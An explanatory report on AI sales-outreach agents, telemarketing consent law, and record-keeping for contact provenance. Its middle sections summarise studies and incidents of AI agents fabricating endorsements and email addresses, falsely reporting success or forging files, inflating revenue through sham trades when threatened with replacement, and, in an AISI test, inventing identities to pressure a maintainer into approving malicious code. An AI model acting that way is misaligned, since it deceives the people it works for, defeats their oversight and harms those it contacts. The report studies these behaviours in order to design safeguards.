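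On August 5, 2026, a federal court in New York dismissed David Tom's lawsuit against Delancey Street Group, Kelley Drye reported. When a text asked whether he wanted more information, Tom had answered "Yes" and given an email address. He then asked for emails only, because he was about to board a plane. He later said he had feigned interest to find out who was texting him. The court held that his "Yes" counted as permission even if he was pretending, and that his request for emails didn't withdraw it. That left at most one text without consent, and a Do Not Call Registry claim requires more than one in 12 months.

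*MASSIVE WIN!* (TCPAWorld, 2026) describes Tom's conduct as an attempt to set up a lawsuit and says he boasted on TCPAWorld's podcast about putting small businesses out of business. But his explanation is also plausible, because callers often hide who they are, and someone who hangs up at once may never learn which company to sue. After this ruling, a person who plays along to find out may lose the right to sue over the messages that follow.

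QuoteWizard likewise accused Mantha of having "manufactured" his claim with help from an experienced plaintiff and his future lawyer. Mantha had answered the eighth text with "How do I get a quote?" Sorokin saw nothing wrong with getting advice after receiving unsolicited texts, and held that the reply couldn't count as consent to the eight messages before it. Unlike Tom, Mantha had said nothing until he had already received enough texts for a claim.

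## How AI agents come to invent contacts, claims and results

A company can end up calling people on false leads even if no vendor has cheated it, because its own outreach agent may guess an address, assume that someone consented, or report work it never did. This can happen in small steps, without anyone planning a fraud, when the agent has a target it can't honestly meet and a database that accepts whatever it enters.

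### A hundred leads by Friday

Suppose a company that sells scheduling software to roofing firms tells its agent to deliver 100 qualified leads by Friday. Each lead needs the owner's name, a working email address, consent to an AI voice call and some sign of interest. By Thursday night the agent has found 62 owners who meet all four conditions. It could deliver those and report that it is 38 short, or it could make up the number like this:

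| Leads | What the agent found | What it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | Everything the company asked for | The facts |
| 15 | A name but no email address | An address guessed from a colleague's |
| 12 | An owner who signed up for an email newsletter | "Consent: yes" |
| 11 | An owner who replied "maybe next year" | "Interested" |

Some of the 62 may have shown interest because of a false claim, if the agent told owners that 300 Texas roofers already used the software and had no source for that number. On Friday the agent reports "100 qualified leads delivered". The records look complete, so the sales manager has no reason to open them, and on Monday the company's voice agent phones the 12 newsletter readers. Each of those calls could cost the company $500 under the TCPA.

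The same false entry can be an error, a fabrication or a deliberate deception. "Consent: yes" is an error if the agent misread a newsletter form as consent to calls. It is a fabrication if the agent never looked for a form and filled in the field anyway. It is a deliberate deception if the agent worked out that the form didn't cover calls, then entered "yes" to make the company believe it did.

Someone has to read the trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, to tell which it was. Even that may not settle it, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The TCPA makes the caller liable whatever it believed, so the difference hardly matters to the roofer. The cause still matters to the company, because clearer forms would prevent a misreading but wouldn't stop an agent from filling gaps with guesses.

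### Agents that wrote to real people

The closest documented case to lead generation comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers, internet access and a group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

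Many of the false statements grew out of a rejection. The agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and only one charity, Heifer International, replied. It turned them down twice, through different representatives. The story then changed as it passed between the agents:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that Heifer had declined, but took the reply as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool.
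2. It told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof".
3. Haiku 4.5 wrote in emails that Heifer had adopted the tool. Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes.
4. Opus 4.1, which had received one of the two rejections itself, ended up describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

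This seems to have started with a reasoning error by Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 is harder to excuse because its memory contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning, and thought the models might hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The agents also made things up when no colleague had misled them. In a second campaign, for a daily puzzle game, most of them wrote accurate emails at first but began including falsehoods after five or ten. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game. Sonnet 3.7 worked out what a persuasive email should contain and made up testimonials and user numbers to fit. Its only recorded reason for the numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

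When OpenAI's o3 lacked a piece of information, it often made up a plausible placeholder and later treated it as real. The Village compresses its agents' memories over time, so a note that a detail is invented can disappear while the detail survives. This could easily corrupt a lead database, because an email address that an agent first marked as a guess could later look like any other address.

Some of the false reports went to people following the project. Sonnet 3.7 told them it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online shop. A fan then wrote in to point out that it had done neither.

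Nobody gave these agents a quota like the 100 leads, so pressure from a numerical target can't explain what they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while GPT-5 sent seven that included invented endorsements. Seven emails are too few to rank the models by, and newer versions have since replaced all the models.

In another case, an agent called Gaskell emailed a journalist about a tech networking event that seven AI agents were organising, with three people supervising. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* reports that Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters. The agent refused to name them because its media list was confidential, then revealed their names when the journalist asked for its raw logs. According to the logs, another agent had ordered £1,426 of catering without approval.

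The false "exclusive" may have been an error, since an agent can use the word without tracking what it promises. Khubair Nazir, the Manchester student behind the project, said the agents couldn't tell public conversations from private ones. A sales agent with the same weakness could give its whole lead list to anyone who asked in the right way.

### Fake people who approved an agent's work

The clearest signs of deliberate deception come from a security test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge on them. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

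In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteers, created several fake identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It needed a person's approval to reach its goal, and it made up people to help it get that approval. An outreach agent that needs proof of consent is in a somewhat similar position.

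The conditions were unusual, however. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that the people were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

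### Reporting success after a failure

When the agent in the lead example reports 100 leads instead of 62, it is deceiving the company it works for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for this kind of behaviour. They wrote 200 tasks that involved reading or downloading a file, then made the tasks impossible, for instance by disabling a tool.

One definition of upward deception compares the agent's final report *R* with its trajectory *τ*. A function Φ is 1 if the agent appears to have achieved the goal *g*, and 0 otherwise. Upward deception occurs when Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*), meaning the report shows a success but the trajectory shows a failure. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers fabrications and some errors as well as deliberate lies.

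The table gives the average rate for each type of task. The last column adds a comparable problem in lead work, which the researchers didn't test.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average rate | Comparable problem with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| It couldn't open the file | Gave an answer without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | The customer database won't load |
| The file lacked the answer | Gave an answer anyway | 76.4% | The firm's website lists no email address |
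| It couldn't open the file, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | The right consent form is missing, but an older one is there |
| It had no download tool | Created a fake file and passed it off as the download | 22.3% | The consent certificate won't open |
| The file didn't exist | Created a fake file and passed it off as the download | About 45% | Nobody ever made a certificate |

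Given the logs, some of these results are hard to call honest mistakes. One agent searched for the dose of a medicine, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose. In other cases, agents wrote whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested names and analysed them as if they were genuine.

In the tasks where the real file didn't exist, GPT-5 never passed off a fake one as real. It often wrote a substitute but labelled the contents as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest. GPT-5 also judged the whole experiment, including its own answers, so its good score deserves some caution.

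The form of the answer made a large difference. Many tasks required the agent to choose from a list or reply in a fixed format. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had deceived most:

| Model | Unreported failures with a fixed format | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% |

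A sales database with a required email field is also a fixed format. If the database can't save a lead while the field is empty, the agent can either abandon the lead or enter something that looks like an email address.

Guo and colleagues also told the same three models not to guess and to report any problems. False results fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM. That one instruction prevented roughly 40% to 60% of the false results, so Guo and colleagues understate the effect when they call it limited. But a company can't rely on an agent to fill in consent records unsupervised if it still hides a quarter of its failures.

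Guo and colleagues suggest two causes. Training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and a broken tool often produces only a short error message that the agent can treat as a minor glitch. Both are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either directly.

An agent may also invent excuses when a company leaves it no honest way to answer. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) had GPT-4o play a bank's customer-service agent while another model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The bank's rules blocked what the customer wanted. When GPT-4o could refer the customer elsewhere, share what it knew or admit to being an AI, it invented no technical excuses in 360 turns of conversation. After the researchers removed some of these options, in six of eight longer sessions it blamed faults in computer systems that its instructions never mentioned.

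The researchers had also told the agent that it could give plausible explanations, and had hinted at excuses of this kind. The hints weren't enough alone, since some conversations included them but had no invented excuses. But the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have made up excuses without the hints. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Instructions for lead generation can easily create the same problem. If an agent must deliver exactly 100 leads, can't leave a field empty and can't ask for more time, it has no honest way to finish the job when it finds only 62.

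### What a target and a threat can do

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on targets. In this simulation, AI agents run six firms that grow, roast and sell coffee. When the agents only had to maximise profit over 90 simulated days, none of the models tested traded with the rival roaster or even messaged it.

The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target. They told each agent that the board would replace it if it failed, that profit and costs didn't matter, and that it could choose how to reach the target.

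GPT-6 Astra, running one of two coffee roasters, looked for a way to create revenue without customers. On the first day of one run, it proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, far above the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, but neither would be better off. Whether the trade happened depended on the model running the other roaster. The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated trade.

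| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target and threat, but refused because the trade would have "no real economic substance". The threat therefore doesn't affect every model in the same way.

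The last column shows what happened when the simulation marked down overpriced stock before calculating profit. Most of the inflated trades stopped, but two GPT-6 Astra agents began manipulating the market price used in the new valuation. They held back coffee from shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed. If a company scores its agent on verified email addresses instead of filled-in ones, the agent could similarly look for a way around the verification.

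The experiment combined the target, the threat and permission to use any method, so it can't show which mattered most. A sales manager who tells an agent "100 leads by Friday, I don't care how" combines at least two of them. Adding one sentence, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades, and the agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. Each condition was run only three times, but adding such a sentence to an outreach agent's instructions takes little effort.

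However, AI agents may break a rule in their instructions when they face other pressures. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier for office toner. The law in the scenario required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified one cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800. When the instructions simply stated the requirement, ten of the 12 models obeyed every time.

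The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the difference between the two prices. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, but five models still complied every time. Pressure from managers and from employees with deadlines or tight budgets also led to many violations.

This is the closest experiment to an agent deciding whether to respect a consent rule. It suggests that a company should be careful about telling its agent that an unlawful call costs $500 and that few people sue, because some models may treat the penalty as a price. The agents rarely hid what they were doing. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before breaking it.

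Training can push a model towards false claims even without a threat. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3%, but deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. A company does something similar when it keeps retraining its outreach agent on the messages that got the most replies. Real customers might react differently, particularly after they discover that a claim was false.

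### A business simulation that found no effect of falling revenue

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses to check whether AI agents send more false messages when business is bad, as they should if financial pressure makes them dishonest. They analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulated years, using 13 models. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims.

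Agents whose revenue had fallen over the previous three days weren't detectably more likely to send such emails. The odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so falling revenue could have cut the odds by almost three-quarters or more than doubled them. The result doesn't contradict *CoffeeBench*, because a drop in revenue is different from a fixed target and a threat of replacement.

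Low stock was associated with more misaligned emails, with an odds ratio of 1.58. An agent that is 38 leads short on Thursday is arguably more like a business that has run out of goods than one whose sales are slipping. But when Li and colleagues used other AI models to classify the emails, the association weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

Li and colleagues also examined whether the false claims were lies. Their main classifier found no stated intention to mislead behind the 131 false factual claims for which they had the sender's reasoning. It did find knowing misrepresentation in the reasoning behind 69 emails that had looked harmless. They saw only summaries of the models' reasoning, so they may have missed other cases.

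Carelessness explains part of the problem. In 755 emails, agents could have used their tools to check at least one factual claim, but they did so immediately before sending in only about a fifth of them. Looking up the facts didn't reliably prevent false claims. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, and in 73% of these cases they had read the bank ledger, which showed the truth, within the previous simulated day. An outreach agent with access to a consent record may likewise misstate what it contains.

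### How one agent's shortcut reaches others

Companies often divide outreach among several agents, with one finding contacts, another writing to them and a third checking the results. This division is a safeguard only if the agents don't copy each other's bad behavior.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, which counted as cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork.

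The teams shared a record of earlier work, but it was empty in the first round, so these agents had no teammate's cheating to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. An instruction such as "a lead counts once every field is full" similarly sets a condition for acceptance that doesn't require the contents to be true.

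From the second round on, the record listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Code that passed the tests by cheating would appear as accepted, so the other agents could see that the shortcut worked.

The percentages come from programming, where cheating meant exploiting one known fault, so they may not apply to sales. But agents in other settings have picked up falsehoods and shortcuts from one another. The AI Village agents repeated Sonnet 4.5's claim about Heifer and exaggerated it. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the vending-machine simulation, the odds that an agent would send a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same business. If an outreach team shares a file of successful leads, other agents could learn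 to guess addresses from a single guessed address marked "accepted".

### Who has falsified consent so far

None of these deployments or experiments shows an AI agent laundering consent without human direction. The AI Village agents invented endorsements, and the agent in AISI's test invented people to help get its code approved, but none of them made up anyone's permission for a sales call. Such a case may have gone unnoticed, and a company that discovered one would have good reasons not to disclose it.

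The evidence is strongest for invented addresses and sales claims, because the AI Village agents produced both in real outreach. All 11 models that Guo and colleagues tested hid failures, but the tasks were designed to be impossible, so the rates should be lower when most leads can be found. The evidence for assumed consent is indirect. Models that invent missing files and break a purchasing rule to save money would probably sometimes write "yes" in an empty consent field, but these studies didn't measure how often. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour shows that newer models can still have these problems, and models differ too much for a company to rely on an average.

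In the known criminal cases, people gave the orders. They allegedly arranged AI-made recordings of Medicare patients, and they ran the scheme at Troy Health, a North Carolina company that sells private Medicare plans. According to the Department of Justice's *Troy Health, Inc. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement*, Troy admitted enrolling people without their knowledge or consent from about October 2020 to the end of 2022.

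In 2021 a Troy executive presented the board with an "aggressive but achievable" plan to triple enrolment in the next open enrolment period. At an executive's direction, managers used Troy's own software to get into pharmacy records and customer lists without authorisation. Sales staff then phoned people on the lists and claimed to be calling on behalf of their pharmacy. They described Troy's plan as a supplement to existing cover, when it was a new plan.

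Troy also skipped the phone call and enrolled people directly from the lists. It added more than 2,700 members between January and March 2022, many through automatic or batch enrolments. Its AI platform, Troy.ai, had a smaller part. Pharmacies could use it to submit referrals, and Troy offered them kickbacks to do so. Nothing in the admissions suggests that an AI system decided to enrol anyone.

Troy agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $1,430,008, which the government had adjusted to what the company could afford. An outreach agent with the same target, lists and enrolment software could have done what Troy's staff did. But the enrolments left obvious evidence. On March 2, 2022, Troy signed up more than 300 people about one minute apart, which would have taken around five hours without a break. Troy reported its batch enrolments to Medicare before the Justice Department learned of them.

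## Recording where each contact came from in an agent pipeline

Troy's batch enrolments were easy to spot because the records kept the time of each one. A contact record that passes through a chain of agents and databases can lose its date, its source and the person's refusal, even when every program works as designed.

Suppose a company called Ridgeline sells scheduling software to roofing firms and uses AI agents to find and phone their owners. In January, Teresa Boyd, who owns a roofing firm in Waco, Texas, ticked a box on a webinar form to let Nailbook, an accounting-software company, phone her office about its product. Ridgeline bought Nailbook's list of attendees in February, and its agents came across her again in April.

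| Step | What happens | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, April 6 | An agent finds Boyd in a trade directory meant only for homeowners who need a roofer. It saves her name and firm. | The page's address and the limit on its use |
| Enrichment service, April 6 | The service supplies a mobile number. | Where and when the service got it |
| Customer database, April 6 | Software merges this entry with the one from the webinar. The new entry has the mobile number and "Consent: yes". | The seller she named and the January date |
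| Agent's memory, April 7 | The agent saves a note: "Teresa Boyd is happy to take a call." | The form behind the note |
| Second agent, April 9 | It receives the note and the mobile number. | A refusal Boyd sent on April 8 |
| Dialler, April 10 | It phones her mobile and plays an AI voice. | Everything but the number and the script |

Boyd had answered one of Ridgeline's emails on April 8 with "Please don't phone me." Ridgeline's software put her office number on the suppression list, but nothing updated the agent's note.

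The merge did the most damage because it extended the consent she gave by ticking a box in January to a number she hadn't provided and a company she hadn't named. Resale between companies can extend consent in the same way, but here one company did it in an afternoon.

### Four ways to fill a phone field

Boyd might have typed her mobile number into a form, or a broker might have sold it. A scraper might have copied it from an online profile, or an agent might have guessed it by changing the last digits of another number. The database stores the same ten digits in each case, so checking their format can't show where the number came from.

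Labels from data vendors don't reliably show where an address came from. Apollo, a sales platform that supplies contact details, marks an email address "Verified" once it has confirmed that the address is valid, and this can include addresses that customers uploaded. An agent could therefore guess Boyd's address, upload it and get it back marked "Verified". Apollo's "Unverified" label can mean that Apollo has little confidence in an address, or that someone typed it in, imported it from a spreadsheet or copied it from another database.

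Some vendors have openly sold guessed email addresses. Store Leads' *Configurable Email Statuses* (2022) announced that customers could choose to receive Apollo's "extrapolated" addresses as well as verified ones. Wrong guesses are harder to catch at domains that accept mail sent to any address, because the email may not bounce. The "extrapolated" and "verified" labels help a sales team judge whether an email will arrive, but not whether the person agreed to anything.

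### Disputes over scraped and listed contacts

Ridgeline could ask the enrichment service where it got Boyd's mobile number. Platforms and individuals have asked similar questions about the databases that outreach tools use.

LinkedIn forbids software that scrapes its members' profiles. MarTech's *Are more lead gen providers disappearing from LinkedIn?* (2025) reported that the company pages of two sales platforms, Apollo and Seamless.ai, disappeared from the site in March 2025. *LinkedIn's B2B Data Crackdown* (Rahn, 2026) notes that public evidence never established the cause, though the removals looked like a punishment for scraping because both companies had browser extensions that salespeople used to take data from LinkedIn. Rahn adds that Apollo's page was back by July 2026. Rahn works for LeadGenius, which also sells contact data and so had little reason to defend Apollo.

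LinkedIn alleged in an October 2025 lawsuit that ProAPIs ran millions of fake accounts to copy members' data and charged customers up to $15,000 a month, according to The Record's *LinkedIn sues software company allegedly scraping data from millions of profiles*. ProAPIs didn't respond when Bloomberg Government requested comment for *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data*.

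Scraping profiles can breach a site's contract terms even if the profiles are public, which is the usual defence. In LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ, an appeals court limited the use of a federal computer-access law against copying public pages. But LinkedIn still won on its contract terms, Rahn notes, and in 2022 hiQ accepted a permanent ban on scraping the site.

A Colorado law prohibits listing a person's mobile number in a directory for a commercial purpose without their consent, and individuals have sued suppliers of business contacts under it. Legal Newsline reported that Janelle Cochrane brought a class action in April 2025 against ZenLeads, the company behind Apollo. ZoomInfo, another large supplier, faces similar allegations, according to *ZoomInfo Accused Of Illegally Selling Cellphone Numbers* (Foretek, 2025). Lusha and Datanyze are also defendants, according to the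 law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which explains that the plaintiffs object to "teaser" results that show some of a person's data and offer to sell the rest.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado’s Telemarketing Law Spurs Wave Of Lawsuits Against Unexpected Companies* says it is unclear whether a searchable sales database is a "directory", because neither the courts nor the legislature has defined the word. One settlement would pay $6,362,167 to an estimated 908,881 people, or about $7 each before fees. Clark Hill's *Emerging Privacy Class Actions* (2026) describes it as the first settlement under this law whose figures are public, and reports that a judge gave it preliminary approval on June 30, 2026.

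These disputes are about who may copy, list or sell contact data. Even if the enrichment service obtained Boyd's mobile number lawfully, she never agreed to an AI call from Ridgeline.

### The "Active Listening" case

A vendor can also lie about what its data is. In 2023 Cox Media Group (CMG), an Atlanta media company, began offering small businesses a service called Active Listening. CMG claimed that phones, televisions and smart speakers picked up people's conversations and that AI identified who needed a particular product. On its website, CMG conceded that this was creepy but said it was great for marketing. Each business would get a weekly list of likely customers in its area.

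According to the FTC's August 2026 complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, CMG was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and its service used no voice data. The people on the lists were only presumed to have certain interests or characteristics. A business that wanted customers within ten miles of Orlando would get a nationwide list on which only a fraction of the people were nearby.

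CMG bought the service from MindSift, a New Hampshire firm that worked with 1010 Digital Works in Wisconsin. When customers doubted that the service worked, CMG's staff named Amazon, Google and Samsung as sources of voice data. When customers asked whether it was legal, CMG replied that people had "opted in" by accepting the terms of their apps and devices. MindSift had written some of CMG's answers, including one suggesting that Facebook or Google would confirm people's consent when the customer uploaded the list. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, MindSift also gave CMG a broader assurance to pass on, that all its data came "exclusively from users who have explicitly opted in".

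The FTC rejected the argument that people opt in to the use of voice data from inside their homes when they click through terms they must accept to use an app. If Active Listening had worked as advertised, it would have broken the law for lack of consent. It didn't work, so CMG was claiming consent to a use of voice data that never happened.

In May 2026 the companies agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $930,000 to compensate CMG's customers, $880,000 of it from CMG and $25,000 each from MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The FTC also accused those two of giving CMG the means to deceive its customers, including the marketing copy and the scripted answers. The orders became final on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). For 20 years, the companies may not misrepresent their services, their local targeting or people's consent to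 the use of voice data. They must also keep for five years any evidence that contradicts their claims on these subjects.

The complaints don't accuse the small businesses of emailing anyone unlawfully. But if a business had given such a list to a calling agent, the contacts would have been labeled "opted in" without having consented to calls. Asking for the source of each address might have exposed the problem, because the addresses came from a data broker. Checking where a few dozen of the people lived would probably have been a quicker way to find it.

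### A contact record, field by field

The FTC's list of what telemarketers must keep to prove consent is a good starting point for a contact record. As the Federal Register's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) sets out, the company needs:

- the person's name and phone number;
- a copy of the request for consent, in the form the person saw;
- a copy of the consent itself;
- the date and purpose of the consent.

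A screenshot can be enough to prove consent if it accurately shows what the person saw and submitted, but an IP address with a timestamp is not enough. For spoken consent, the company must record the question as well as the answer, because a "yes" alone proves little. According to National Law Review's *Are you prepared?*, companies must keep these records for five years, up from two.

The TSR generally doesn't cover sales calls to businesses such as Boyd's. Ridgeline would still need much the same evidence to defend itself under the TCPA, along with a history of what its own agents did. A proper record for Boyd would look like this:

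| Field | Boyd's entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Teresa Boyd, Boyd Roofing |
| Office number | She gave it to Nailbook on January 14. |
| Mobile number | Ridgeline bought it from an enrichment service on April 6. Original source unknown. |
| Who collected the consent | Nailbook Inc., on its webinar page |
| Exact text shown | "Nailbook may phone my office about its accounting software." Copy of the page attached. |
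| What she did | Ticked an empty box and pressed "Register" on January 14 at 10:32 a.m. |
| Seller named | Nailbook Inc. |
| Permitted purpose and method | Calls about accounting software. No mention of an artificial voice. |
| Transfers | Nailbook to Ridgeline, February 20 |
| Changes | The outreach agent added the mobile number on April 6. |
| Withdrawals | "Please don't phone me," by email to Ridgeline on April 8. Applies to all her numbers. |
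| Evidence checked | A Ridgeline employee compared the page with Nailbook's log on February 21. |

The record lists an origin for each number, so buying the mobile number doesn't affect what it shows about the office number. It also keeps the dates separate, because a single "last updated" field would make a consent from January look like one from April. The seller should appear under its legal name, as the Federal Register notice also calls for, because a brand name may not identify the company that is allowed to call. A company whose legal name would mean nothing to consumers may have to do more to ensure they know whom they are authorising.

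Keeping these records costs money. During the FTC's rulemaking, the Enterprise Communications Advocacy Coalition, an industry group whose members make hundreds of millions of calls a year, objected to the expense of storing details of each call. The FTC dropped some of the recordkeeping requirements for manually dialed calls but kept them for automated campaigns, reasoning that the software used in those campaigns already produces such records.

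Privacy groups worried that detailed records of people's contacts and purchases would be valuable enough to steal or sell. The FTC responded by banning companies from selling the lists they create to comply with the record-keeping rules, or using them for other purposes. A company that applied the same rule to its contact records would keep its sales agents from mining them for new prospects.

### What PROV and the consent standard supply

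Ridgeline could record this history using PROV, an existing standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that describes where data came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person, organisation or software responsible. In Boyd's case, the merge is an activity that used two older entries and generated a new one. Anyone checking why the new entry reads "Consent: yes" can follow the links back to Nailbook's form and find that the mobile number came from somewhere else.

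*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. A developer adds a short marker to the code of each tool, and the system records the tool's inputs and outputs. It also saves each prompt sent to the model, the response, and settings such as the model's name. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a similar design that links each tool call to the model responses that led to it.

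Souza and colleagues built their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's mistake in one layer can affect its decisions about the next. The evaluation was preliminary, and the researchers could add recording code to the tools. Ridgeline can record that it bought a number from an enrichment service, but it needs the service's cooperation to record how the service got the number.

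PROV has no ready-made fields for consent. ISO/IEC TS 27560, a technical specification from 2023, provides a common structure for recording a person's consent to the use of their data. According to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies*, which listed it as under revision in July 2026, it is meant to help companies exchange these records and manage them over time. Companies can add fields as long as they keep the mandatory ones, so Ridgeline could add one for artificial voices. *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* (Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, 2024) explains how to write the records in a form that software can read.

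The specification also covers consent receipts, which give people a record of what they agreed to. A receipt could expose a false consent if it reaches someone who never consented, though the email address on a made-up lead may also be fake.

Following both standards still wouldn't settle whether a call was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an agent's action from what supports it. A complete log would show that the note in the agent's memory led to Boyd's call, but someone would still have to read Nailbook's form to see that it gave Ridgeline no permission. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey tests the whole chain from source to action, so a buyer has no established way to test a vendor's claim that its agent is fully traceable.

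### Keeping consent out of an agent's memory

The agent inferred that Boyd was "happy to take a call", but its note looked like something she had said. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* that this happens because most agents store memories as plain text, without marking which parts are evidence and which are the model's own conclusions. Their system, MemIR, stores the two separately and requires each conclusion to point to the exact words that support it.

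On a test with very long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the next-best system. It scored only 32.3 on questions involving contradictory statements, such as an old yes and a newer no. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, and current models would probably do better, but these scores are still too low to rely on when deciding whether to phone someone.

Linking each memory to its evidence doesn't always prevent false claims. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that an agent can combine two well-supported facts into a claim that neither supports. For example, it may be true that Boyd agreed to a call and that Boyd's mobile number ends in 0142, but false that Boyd agreed to a call on that number.

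Refusals are hard to handle because a search can still match an outdated memory. If the second agent searches for "Can I call Teresa Boyd?", the old note matches closely. *PACMI* (2026) proposes linking each memory to the ones it depends on, so that new evidence against a memory can also invalidate whatever the agent derived from it. Boyd's refusal would cancel both the note and the instruction to the second agent. Her January consent would remain on file as history, which Ridgeline might need in a dispute.

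More simply, Ridgeline can require its agents to look up the current consent record each time instead of relying on memory.

### What agents may change, and what stops a call

How reliable that record is depends on which people and programs can edit it. Ridgeline could let its agents read a person's consent status but allow only the form system, or an employee who has checked the evidence, to enter a "yes". The evidence should also come from a place the agents can't write to, because the models tested by Guo and colleagues sometimes created fake files when they couldn't get the real ones. Any agent should be able to record a refusal immediately, however, since a mistaken refusal loses at most a sale, while a missed one could cost $500 or more per call.

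This rule takes staff time and delays calls. If the agents forward 60 possible consents a day and each takes three minutes to check, someone spends three hours a day checking them. A roofer who writes "have your AI call me in the next ten minutes" may be back at work before anyone approves the call.

The dialler should also block calls when the required evidence is missing. This rule has to vary by method of contact. Missing consent should stop an AI call to Boyd's mobile, but it needn't stop a marketing email if she hasn't opted out of those. Some people who did agree will never get a call. Suppose Ridgeline has full evidence for 600 of its 1,000 contacts, and 150 of the other 400 really agreed to AI calls. Phoning all 400 would mean calling 250 people who never agreed. If each call earns an average of $10, those 400 calls would bring in $4,000, and eight awards of $500 would equal that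 amount.

The database should accept "unknown" in any consent field, because an agent required to fill every field might guess. The dialler should then block calls to contacts whose consent details are unknown.

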